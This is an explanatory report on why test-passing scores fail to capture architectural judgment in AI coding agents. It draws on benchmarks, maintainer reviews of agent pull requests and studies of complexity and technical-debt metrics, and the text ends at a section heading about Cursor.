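# Measuring architectural judgment in coding agents beyond whether tests pass

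## What is architectural judgment, and why do tests miss it?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools to read, edit and run code in a repository (the files that make up a software project). Researchers mostly score these agents by running tests on the code they submit. Running tests is a fairly easy way to find out whether the code does what someone asked for, but it gives very little information about how much work the code will take to change later.

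Architectural judgment is the ability to choose, among designs that all work now, one that suits the software's likely future. Because all of these designs pass the tests, test scores cannot distinguish a good choice from a poor one.

### What a test-based benchmark scores

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard format with *SWE-bench*, a benchmark built from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and decide whether to merge. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, such as a bug report or feature request, and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

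For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the golden patch, which is the human-written change that maintainers merged. After the agent submits its own change, the benchmark software runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and must now pass, as evidence that the agent resolved the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed on the old code and must still pass, as evidence that the agent broke nothing else. A typical task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official protocol as counting a partial fix the same as no fix, so a submission fails if even one test fails. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the submitted code passes every test.

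The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later benchmarks that extend the idea to other programming languages, issues with images and larger features. The best-known later version is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The best model in the 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of the original tasks, and by February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%.

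Most of these tasks leave little room for architectural judgment. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the engineers who screened the set estimated that 39% of the tasks would take under 15 minutes and another 52% would take 15 minutes to an hour. The golden patches for the quickest group change five lines on average. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and Brand and Denain list system design among the things the benchmark does not capture.

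Bigger tasks would help with that, but they would not make the tests informative about design. In one task, for example, the issue asks that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read the type hints in the code, so that a parameter declared as a string appears as one in the diagram. The human developer happened to put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the tests import that function by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent that solves the problem under any other function name therefore fails. These tests do depend on the code's internal structure, but only on a name that the agent would have to guess.

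OpenAI's remedy is that tests should not depend on unimportant implementation details. That is surely right for a test of behaviour, but the more carefully someone writes a test so that every correct solution passes, the less you can tell from a pass about how the solution is organised.

### Architecture, coupling and debt

Architecture is how a program is divided into parts, what each part is responsible for, and which parts depend on which. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces changes in others. Maintainability is how easily and safely a particular maintainer can understand and change the code. It depends on the maintainer because code that is easy for its author can baffle a newcomer.

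Technical debt is the extra work that earlier design shortcuts add to future changes. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on financial software. Cunningham noticed that immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer", but that too much of it makes a program impossible to master. He compared shipping such code to borrowing money. It speeds up development, but the team then pays interest in every minute it spends working around code that is not quite right. Cunningham considered a little debt useful if the team promptly repaid it with a rewrite, and dangerous if the team never did.

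So the customer, who runs the program, may be perfectly happy while the debt builds up. A test suite is in the customer's position.

### Two designs for one program

A clear demonstration comes from Parnas (1972), *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "Tests miss design" also yields "miss design tests" and "design tests miss". It then prints the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write it in a week or two.

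Parnas thought most programmers would propose the flowchart design, which has one module for each processing step (input, circular shift, alphabetizing and output) and a fifth that runs the others in order. These modules communicate through shared tables in memory. The input module packs four characters into each machine word, and the other modules work directly with that layout.

The information-hiding design starts from a list of decisions that are likely to change and assigns each one to a single module. A line-storage module holds the text, and other modules read a character by calling a function with its line, word and position. Nothing outside line storage depends on how the characters are stored in memory. The circular shifter and the alphabetizer offer similar functions.

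Parnas then went through five plausible changes and worked out which modules each one would touch.

| Likely change | Flowchart design (5 modules) | Information-hiding design (6 modules) |
|---|---|---|
| New input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop holding all lines in main memory | all 5 | 1 (line storage) |
| Pack the characters differently | all 5 | 1 (line storage) |
| Store the shifts themselves, not an index to them | 3 (shift, alphabetizing, output) | 1 (circular shifter) |
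| Sort on demand, not once in advance | at least 2 (alphabetizing, output) | 1 (alphabetizer) |

Both designs work. Parnas observed that the two systems could conceivably be identical once assembled into machine code, because "the runnable representation need only be used for running". People use other representations, above all the source code, to change and understand the program. Tests execute only the runnable one, so in the extreme case Parnas describes, no test suite could distinguish the two designs.

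The argument has limits. Parnas ran no experiment and counted modules rather than hours of work. Parnas also chose the five changes, and if only the input format ever changed, the designs would do equally well. The information-hiding design runs more slowly if every one of its small functions becomes an ordinary procedure call. Parnas, who set out the principle, later found a mistake in his own design. The circular shifter's specification required the shifts to come in a particular order, which nobody needed and which ruled out a simpler version that produced them already sorted.

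### A code-search tool in five steps

A present-day example comes from Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents must keep extending their own earlier code. One of its problems asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. The requirements arrive one step at a time:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns).
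2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Match code by its structure, using patterns with placeholders that stand for any single code element.
4. Select particular kinds of code element, and fix matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

Suppose one agent hard-codes Python wherever the program depends on the language. The file scan looks for names ending in `.py`, the check on incoming rules accepts only "python", and a rule that names no language defaults to Python. Suppose another agent keeps a record for each language, with its name and file extensions, and has the rest of the program read those records. At step 3, this agent adds a parser to each record. A parser turns program text into a tree of code elements, and all the parsers support the same set of function calls, called the parser interface.

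At step 2, the hard-coded version needs edits in three places for each new language: the file scan, the rule check and the default. By step 5, pattern parsing and code-element selection also contain language-specific logic, so each new language needs five edits. The interface version needs one new record per language. With two languages added at step 2 and three at step 5, the hard-coded version needs 3 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 21 edits, and the interface version needs 5 new records. These counts are illustrative. They are based on the requirements and a guess at a typical program, and nobody has measured them in an agent's code. They also overstate the interface version's advantage, because a record for Rust needs a working Rust parser, which takes about the same work in either design.

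The main benefit of the interface is that the agent doesn't have to search for scattered places and risk missing one. If the agent forgets the default at step 5, a rule that names no language will silently skip every Rust file. A test could catch that bug at step 5, but the decision that made it likely was made at step 1, when both versions pass.

Orlanski and colleagues say that an agent which hard-codes language logic at step 1 faces cascading rewrites later, while one that builds an extensible parser interface does not. The agent could have anticipated only part of this. The step 1 requirements already give each rule a list of languages, although "python" is the only value allowed, which suggests that more languages are coming, and a table of languages takes almost no work to add. But exact text and regular expressions need no parser, so an agent that built a parsing layer at step 1 would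 have been guessing, albeit correctly.

### Good decisions and good code

The quality of the finished code and the judgment behind it need separate treatment because a design is a bet on which changes will come. In the Artima interview *Working the Program*, Cunningham describes people repeatedly trying to design systems that make tomorrow's work easy, then finding that they had misunderstood that work and made it harder.

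If a flexible design takes *c* extra hours now and would save *s* hours if a certain change arrives, which has probability *p*, then it is worth building when *p* × *s* is greater than *c*. For example, if the table of languages takes one extra hour and would save four, it saves time on average when the chance of new languages is above one in four. An agent that reads the hint in the requirements, puts the chance at 60% and builds the table has decided well, even if the customer then cancels the project's next phase and nobody needs the extra layer. A reviewer who sees only the code may still call it overbuilt.

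An agent can also look good by luck. One that habitually adds an interface to everything will seem to show good judgment on the code-search problem, but it will also clutter a script that someone means to run once and delete. One finished program is therefore weak evidence about judgment. Stronger evidence would come from many tasks, including some where the plain design is right, and from comparing each choice with what the agent could have known at the time.

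In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to extend a C++ function that adds two numbers, first for one numeric type, then for two more, then for a fourth. In 17 of 23 combinations of model and set-up, the agents wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, where a single generic definition would have covered them all. Both versions pass every functional test. A plain function for one type is hard to fault at the first request. By the third, the pattern is visible and another copy is harder to defend, though four one-line functions are not much of a burden.

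### Reliability and validity

A measure of design has to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same result for the same code. Validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is the effort future changes will require.

The resolve rate is reliable. The official SWE-bench service runs each submission against a fixed snapshot of the repository in a standard software environment, so the same patch should get the same verdict every time. But the resolve rate has almost no validity as a measure of design, for the reasons Parnas gave. Its validity for its intended purpose, measuring whether code works, is also disputed. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the Verified tasks were flawed. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not consistently solved and found serious problems in 59.4% of them.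 That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, not counting any flawed tasks outside the audit.

OpenAI recommended that developers move to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken too. That second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also suggests that measures based on opinion can be unreliable. Experienced engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200.

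Measures of design can be unreliable or invalid. Two experts may rate the same code differently, and if they disagree enough, their ratings can't closely track the effort needed to change it, even if both experts are sensible. A program that counts branches in the code returns the same number every time, but that number may have little to do with how much work a change takes. The direct way to check validity is to have someone change the code later and record how much work it took. This is slow, and the result depends on who makes the change and what the change is.

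## How often do maintainers reject agent code that passes its tests?

Asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge the code is a quicker check than waiting for someone to change it. In the most careful study so far, maintainers rejected about 60% of the agent patches that had passed every test. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged, so some of the agent rejections have little to do with agents.

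That study and a smaller forerunner come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large repositories, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems such as verbose or brittle code, and one did not work properly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a test-passing submission, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task.

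Four submissions is a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. Most of the faults were also in finishing work. A missing documentation page is a good reason not to merge a change, but it is very weak evidence about architecture.

### The blinded review

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). They reviewed 296 agent pull requests, written by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, that covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 golden patches without knowing that these were the original merged fixes.

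METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. The maintainers read it on GitHub, as they would any other pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from people and which from agents, though a maintainer could have recognised an old patch or guessed from the style. The projects' usual automatic checks were not running, so METR told the maintainers the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the agents.

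In its main analysis, METR used maintainers' reviews only for patches that passed the tests and assumed that maintainers would reject every failing patch. To check this assumption, maintainers read 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one issue. That is reassuring, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be nearly one in five.

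On average, the models' resolve rates were 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of patches that maintainers would merge (standard error 2.2). METR's headline gap is smaller, at 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), because it adjusts for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the golden patches, or about 32 of the 47. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

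The two gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%. Dividing by 0.68 raises the 23% to 33%. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted about 39%, or 58% after the adjustment.

The adjusted gap appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest patches, so there is no way to tell whether its larger gap comes from stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

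METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so this is weak evidence. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been state of the art at release, which removed GPT-5. The trend went the other way in scikit-learn.

### Is it right to divide by 0.68?

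Maintainers rejected a third of the golden patches, which their own projects had merged, but many of these rejections were near misses. They rated the average golden patch 90% of the way to mergeable, and rated about 85% of the golden patches at 80% or higher. Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which five developers were unanimous on only 62.4% of 189 patches.

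If the maintainers sometimes reject good patches by mistake, it makes sense to scale the agents' scores up. But dividing by 0.68 corrects for mistakes in one direction only. Suppose a share *q* of a model's reviewed patches truly deserve merging. Maintainers accept 68% of the deserving patches, as they did with the golden ones, and they also accept a share *f* of the undeserving ones. The share they accept overall is then

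*P* = 0.68*q* + *f*(1 − *q*), which rearranges to *q* = (*P* − *f*) / (0.68 − *f*).

METR's adjustment is the special case *f* = 0, in which maintainers never accept a bad patch. The table shows how the results change if they sometimes do. Its last two columns apply the formula to the average figures above, still counting every patch that fails the tests as bad.

| Share of bad patches accepted (*f*) | True quality *q* when *P* = 0.34 | Average merge rate in METR's study, adjusted | Gap from test scores |
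|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 33% | 24 points |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 29% | 28 points |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 23% | 34 points |

So if the maintainers accepted one bad patch in five, the correct gap would be close to the unadjusted one. METR did not measure *f*. Measuring it would require adding patches with known faults to the review, unannounced, and counting how many the maintainers accepted.

Other studies suggest that *f* is above zero. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 agent-written performance fixes that maintainers had merged, and 9 of them brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The formula relates this 30%, the share of merged patches that were bad, to *f*, the share of bad patches that get merged. If 30% of accepted patches were bad and *P* were 0.34, then *q* would be 0.35 and *f* about 0.16. This is only an illustration, since speed is unusually hard to judge by reading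 code. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that they later attracted fixes at 1.62 times the odds of human ones from the same repositories. Reviewers evidently let some faults through, though the odds ratio doesn't show what share.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 golden patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even if *f* is zero, a raw merge rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score anywhere from 0.43 to 0.63.

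The raw rate is enough for judging whether these maintainers would merge an agent's patch. The adjustment matters for comparing agents with people, but that comparison is also uneven because the agents had one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback before a project merges it.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. The table also gives METR's time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because nearly all the tasks are short.

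| Model | Test-passing patches | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers | What changed in the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | (earliest model) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Few more acceptable patches; many failures moved from failing tests to poor quality alone |
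| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker on code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mostly better code quality |

Bugs account for a good part of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. A software executive interviewed about the results in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) said that damage to other code was rarely the reason. The benchmark is known to miss bugs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) proposes generating extra tests on which an agent's patch and the golden patch behave differently, then checking by hand which patches are wrong. Better tests of this kind would shrink METR's gap without anyone assessing design.

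The rejections for code quality are more relevant to architectural judgment, but METR's category mixes style with structure. The golden patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, and fixes this small seldom involve structure. An agent could do well on all 95 tasks by copying the conventions of the surrounding code, which is a useful skill but a different one from choosing a design that suits future changes.

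METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Review can change a patch a great deal. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes a pull request to Apache DataFusion, a database query engine that Lamb helps maintain. The first version had more than 1,200 lines of changes, and the version merged after several rounds of changes had 191. METR's merge rates measure whether the first draft of a small fix is acceptable, so they are at best indirect evidence about architecture.

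### What rejections on GitHub reveal

Agent pull requests in everyday use include larger changes. AIDev, a public dataset of agent activity on GitHub, contains 932,791 agent pull requests from the first seven months of 2025. But maintainers on GitHub, unlike METR's, don't have to explain their decisions.

In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions under 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. In 67.9% of them, nobody had given a reason. Poor design was the main reason for rejecting 5 of the 545 agent pull requests (0.9%) and 6 of the 109 human ones (5.5%). Among only the rejections with a stated reason, the shares are about 3% and 15%.

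These figures favor agents, but they don't show that agents design better than people do, partly because they come from only eleven pull requests.

A more likely explanation is that reviewers explain a design objection when they think the author has put in effort and will learn from it. Lamb used to feel that human contributors deserved that feedback, but stopped giving it to everyone once people could produce a pull request from a short prompt. Human contributors may also attempt changes large enough to have a design worth arguing about.

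Other studies of agent pull requests also trace few rejections to design. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes 2 of 92 rejections of Claude Code's pull requests to a poor choice of design. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejections from popular repositories where a person had commented. Clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests, accounted for 35.7%, and workflow reasons, such as duplicates or inactivity, for 31.2%. The other 33.1% had no visible reason.

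Some rejections don't depend on the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' stated reasons ranged from build failures to a feeling that the code looked AI-written. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that projects such as Flue and tldraw now refuse all outside pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Baltes, 2026) points out that projects that disable pull requests disappear from new samples, so the data increasingly leave out the maintainers who were least willing to accept agent code.

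Raw merge rates are also hard to interpret, because people use different agents for different jobs in different projects, and the rates reflect those differences as well as the code. In Nakashima and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 85.8% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 82.6% of those from humans and 55.0% of those from GitHub Copilot. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* covers, maintainers merged 41% of pull requests from agents and 80% of those from humans.

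Accepted code can have design problems too. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for new functions that repeat what a repository already contains. They represented each function's meaning as a list of numbers, compared every new function with every existing one, and scored each pull request by the highest similarity they found. Across 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, the average score for agents was 0.287, which was 1.87 times the human average of 0.153. Yet in a set of 3,858 Python pull requests, reviewers' comments on agent code were, if anything, more neutral or positive in tone than those on human code.

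Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code hides duplication from reviewers. That would mean *f* is higher for design faults than for bugs, which is a serious problem for measuring design by merge decisions. But their evidence is only suggestive. The duplication figures come from a single project, similar functions are not always redundant, and a polite comment can accompany a rejection. They also did not check whether reviewers noticed the duplicates in the pull requests that contained them.

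### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the blinded review with the much stronger models of 2026. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. The closest substitutes measure something else. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees, but the tasks were Epoch's own work, not pull requests. The FrontierCode benchmark, described in The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), grades code against criteria that maintainers wrote in advance.

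Maintainers' accounts are mixed. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, and says that the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Lamb still sees many AI pull requests that work but solve the wrong problem or treat a symptom rather than the cause, and adds that people's pull requests often do the same.

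One of Lamb's examples is about architecture. Several contributors sent DataFusion separate patches to the code that plans subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for a new kind of query, and each led to further bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers eventually stopped taking the patches and began designing a solution for the general case. A reviewer who saw any one of those patches in isolation, as METR's maintainers saw theirs, could reasonably have approved it.

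## Do complexity and technical-debt metrics predict maintenance cost?

A static metric is a number that a tool computes from source code without running it. Static metrics are reliable and take little computing power, even for hundreds of thousands of changes. It is much less clear whether they predict how much effort later work will take. In the most careful test so far, the length of a file predicted maintenance effort slightly better than twelve measures of bad design combined.

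### Scores for functions and files

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. Imagine the function as a graph, with a node for each block of code and an edge for each possible jump between blocks. With *E* edges and *N* nodes, the complexity is

*M* = *E* − *N* + 2.

Cyclomatic complexity is usually the number of decision points plus one. A function without branches scores 1, and a function with three `if` statements scores 4.

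Cognitive complexity is a later measure from SonarSource, the company behind the code-checking tool SonarQube. It is meant to track how hard code is to read, so it charges extra for nesting:

cognitive complexity = sum of (1 + nesting depth) over all branches and loops, plus small flat charges for things like `else`.

Three consecutive `if` statements score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, although the cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

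The Maintainability Index combines three averages over a program's functions, and higher is better:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *M* − 16.2 ln *L*.

Here *L* is the number of lines, *M* is cyclomatic complexity and *V* is Halstead volume, which is the number of symbols in the function multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols. *Exploring Maintainability Index Variants for Software Maintainability Measurement in Object-Oriented Systems* compares several versions of the formula. The index mostly measures how long the functions are. If the average function doubles in length, *L* doubles and *V* at least doubles, so the index falls by about 15 points. Ten extra branches per function, at the same length, lower it by only 2.3 points.

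These scores do reflect some bad design. In the code-search tool from SlopCodeBench, if an agent checks for six languages with a chain of `if` statements, each language adds a branch and raises the function's complexity. But the main problem with that design is that the checks are in five different places, and a function's score doesn't depend on how many other functions need the same edit.

### Technical debt in hours

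SonarQube checks code against a long list of rules, such as a ban on unused parameters, and assigns each violation an estimated repair time. Its technical-debt ratio compares the total repair time with the estimated cost of writing the program:

debt ratio = total repair time / (time to write one line × number of lines).

By default, SonarQube assumes that each line of code takes 30 minutes to write. A program with 10,000 lines that needs 400 hours of repairs therefore has a technical-debt ratio of 400 / 5,000 = 8%, which gets a B. If someone adds 10,000 lines of pointless code that breaks no rules, the ratio drops to 4% and the program gets an A.

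SonarQube's technical-debt estimate covers only the principal in Cunningham's loan metaphor, which is the work needed to fix the code. It omits the interest, which is the extra work the unfixed code causes later. A messy file that nobody opens again has a large principal but no interest.

SonarQube's repair-time estimates are also inaccurate. In *On the diffuseness of technical debt items and accuracy of remediation time when using SonarQube* (Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, 2020), 81 junior developers fixed violations in 21 open-source Java projects, and the estimates were too high in most cases. Experienced developers would presumably have been faster, which would make the overestimate larger.

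Different tools also find debt in different places. *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (Lefever, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compared several tools on ten projects and found very different results even for basic quantities such as size, complexity and the number of dependency cycles. After adjustment for file size, the tools' lists of the worst files barely overlapped. Each tool is repeatable, but a team that switches tools may get a different answer about the same code.

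Lefever and colleagues also compared the measures with how often each file later needed changes or bug fixes. Apart from size and complexity, measures computed from the code alone did not correlate even moderately with either. Measures based on which files developers had previously changed together correlated more strongly, but they need a change history, which code that an agent has just written doesn't have.

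### Scores for whole programs

Some metrics measure the dependencies between parts of a program, which is closer to what architecture means. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) introduced propagation cost, the share of ordered pairs of modules in which the first depends on the second, directly or through other modules. Each module counts as depending on itself.

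Suppose the code-search tool has four modules in a chain. The command line (A) uses the rule matcher (B), which uses the parser (C), which uses the file reader (D). Then someone editing the file reader imports the list of accepted languages from the command-line module, so D now depends on A.

| Module | Modules it reaches in the chain | Modules it reaches once D depends on A |
|---|---|---|
| A (command line) | 4 | 4 |
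| B (rule matcher) | 3 | 4 |
| C (parser) | 2 | 4 |
| D (file reader) | 1 | 4 |
| Propagation cost | 10/16 = 62.5% | 16/16 = 100% |

A single import raises propagation cost to its maximum but leaves cyclomatic and cognitive complexity unchanged, because no function gains a branch. Before the import, a developer could reuse or test the file reader on its own, but afterwards reusing or testing it requires the whole program.

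Decoupling level, from *Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016), instead measures how independent a program's modules are. The method sorts files into layers, with the files that others rely on at the top, and groups each layer into modules that don't depend on one another. Each module adds to the score in proportion to its share of the program's files, but it adds less if it has more than five files, or as more of the files in lower layers depend on it. A high score means that the program consists mostly of small modules that a team can replace separately.

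Architectural smells are patterns of dependency that designers regard as warning signs. The best known is the cyclic dependency, which the new import creates. Others are the hub, a component with many dependencies in both directions, and the unstable dependency, in which a component depends on one more likely to change than itself. Tools usually report how many of each they find.

All of these scores depend on what counts as a dependency, and for Parnas's two designs that choice reverses the ranking. If only calls between modules count, the flowchart design has a propagation cost of 9/25, or 36%, because its processing steps never call one another, while the information-hiding design scores 18/36, or 50%, and looks worse. If reading another module's tables also counts, the flowchart design rises to 15/25, or 60%. These are rough counts from Parnas's descriptions. Even the second count understates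 the difference for some changes, since a new way of packing characters affects five times as many modules in the flowchart design. Propagation cost measures how far a change could spread, and a good interface stops most changes from spreading even though the dependency remains.

Some evidence suggests that architectural complexity affects maintenance cost. Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, studied eight versions of one company's product and estimated that differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50% drop in developers' productivity. This estimate comes from a single company, and the most complex parts of a product may also be the ones with the most difficult functions.

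### Four companies build the same system

Having several teams build the same system rules out differences in job difficulty. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus describe sending one specification for a web-based information system to 81 companies. Four of them built the system independently, for prices between €18,000 and €61,000, and all four versions went into use in parallel.

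Two years later, all four versions needed work because the underlying platform had changed. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, hired six professional developers from the Czech Republic and Poland to do this work. Each developer did the same three tasks on one version and then on a second. An editor plug-in recorded how long they spent on each file.

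Before the work began, the researchers used two commercial tools to find 12 kinds of code smell, patterns in code that supposedly indicate bad design. The table combines the smell counts with the recorded hours, in order of size.

| Version | Lines of Java | Smells per 1,000 lines | Average hours for the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4,983 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| A | 8,205 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| D | 9,960 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
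| B | 26,679 | 6.0 | 28.4 |

The largest version took the longest to change, although it had the fewest code smells per line. The averages are rough, since each covers only two or three developers. Developers also worked about 40% faster on their second version, and one developer took almost twice as long on version A as another who was also new to it.

Sjøberg and colleagues therefore did their main analysis on individual files, 298 of which were modified by at least one developer. They fitted regression models to predict the time a developer spent on a file. The table below gives adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in time that a model accounts for, with a penalty for using more predictors.

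| Predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Developer, version, and first or second round | 0.15 |
| The same, plus the 12 smells | 0.36 |
| The same, plus file size but no smells | 0.38 |
| The same, plus file size and the 12 smells | 0.42 |
| The same, plus file size and number of changes, with or without smells | 0.58 |

After Sjøberg and colleagues adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 code smells was associated with more effort, and one, in which a class ignores most of what it inherits, was associated with less. Without those adjustments, the smells appear useful. Files with "feature envy", in which code mostly works with another class's data, took noticeably longer to work on, for example. But files with at least one smell were on average twice as long as files with none.

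The adjustment for the number of changes is questionable. That number is how often developers revised a file during the tasks, so if a smell causes people to make several attempts, the adjustment hides part of the smell's harm. The model that adjusts only for file size doesn't have this problem. In that model feature envy still has a small effect (*p* = 0.041), but the researchers tested 12 smells, and one such result could easily be luck.

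The study also provides little evidence about architecture. A file-by-file analysis compares the time spent in different files, so it doesn't capture the extra time needed when developers have to visit ten files where one would do. About a third of the hours went into new files, which had no earlier smells to measure.

*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) examined the same work by comparing whole systems. The Maintainability Index, the structural measures and the two smells it used did not rank the four versions consistently. Only size and low cohesion (classes whose parts have little to do with one another) were strongly associated with more effort. With only four systems, though, a strong association can easily arise by chance.

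Larger studies have more data but worse measures of effort. Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner, in *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators*, tested 12 common metrics on the history of three big open-source systems with more than 10,000 classes, and found no metric that correlated with effort in general. They had no record of working hours, so they counted revised lines instead. In the four-company study, the correlation between hours and changed lines was 0.59 for existing files, so revised lines are only a moderately good substitute for hours.

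All this evidence concerns people. Agents may find different things difficult, but static metrics seem to do no better for them. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that these metrics generally fail to explain why later agents do worse when they build on agent-written code.

### Is size a nuisance or a symptom?

Longer code has more branches, smells and rule violations, and it also takes longer to change. Because of this confounding by size, any metric that grows with length will correlate with effort, even if it contains no other information about design. Dividing by the number of lines doesn't reliably remove the confounding, because complexity per line also varies with length and is often higher in short functions.

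But adjusting for size can also hide bad design. The adjustment is right when one file is twice as long as another because it does twice as much. If the file is longer because an agent copied code it could have reused, the extra length is the damage, and the adjustment removes it from the measurement. In *Needle in the Repo*, some agents wrote a separate copy of a function for each numeric type. Each copy was simple and had no branches, so only the amount of code grew.

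These smell detectors add little information once the line count is known, but that doesn't mean design is irrelevant. In a benchmark where every agent gets the same task, the size of the job is fixed, so a large difference in solution length is worth reporting without adjustment. The cause of the difference still needs checking, because a longer solution may simply handle more errors.

### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

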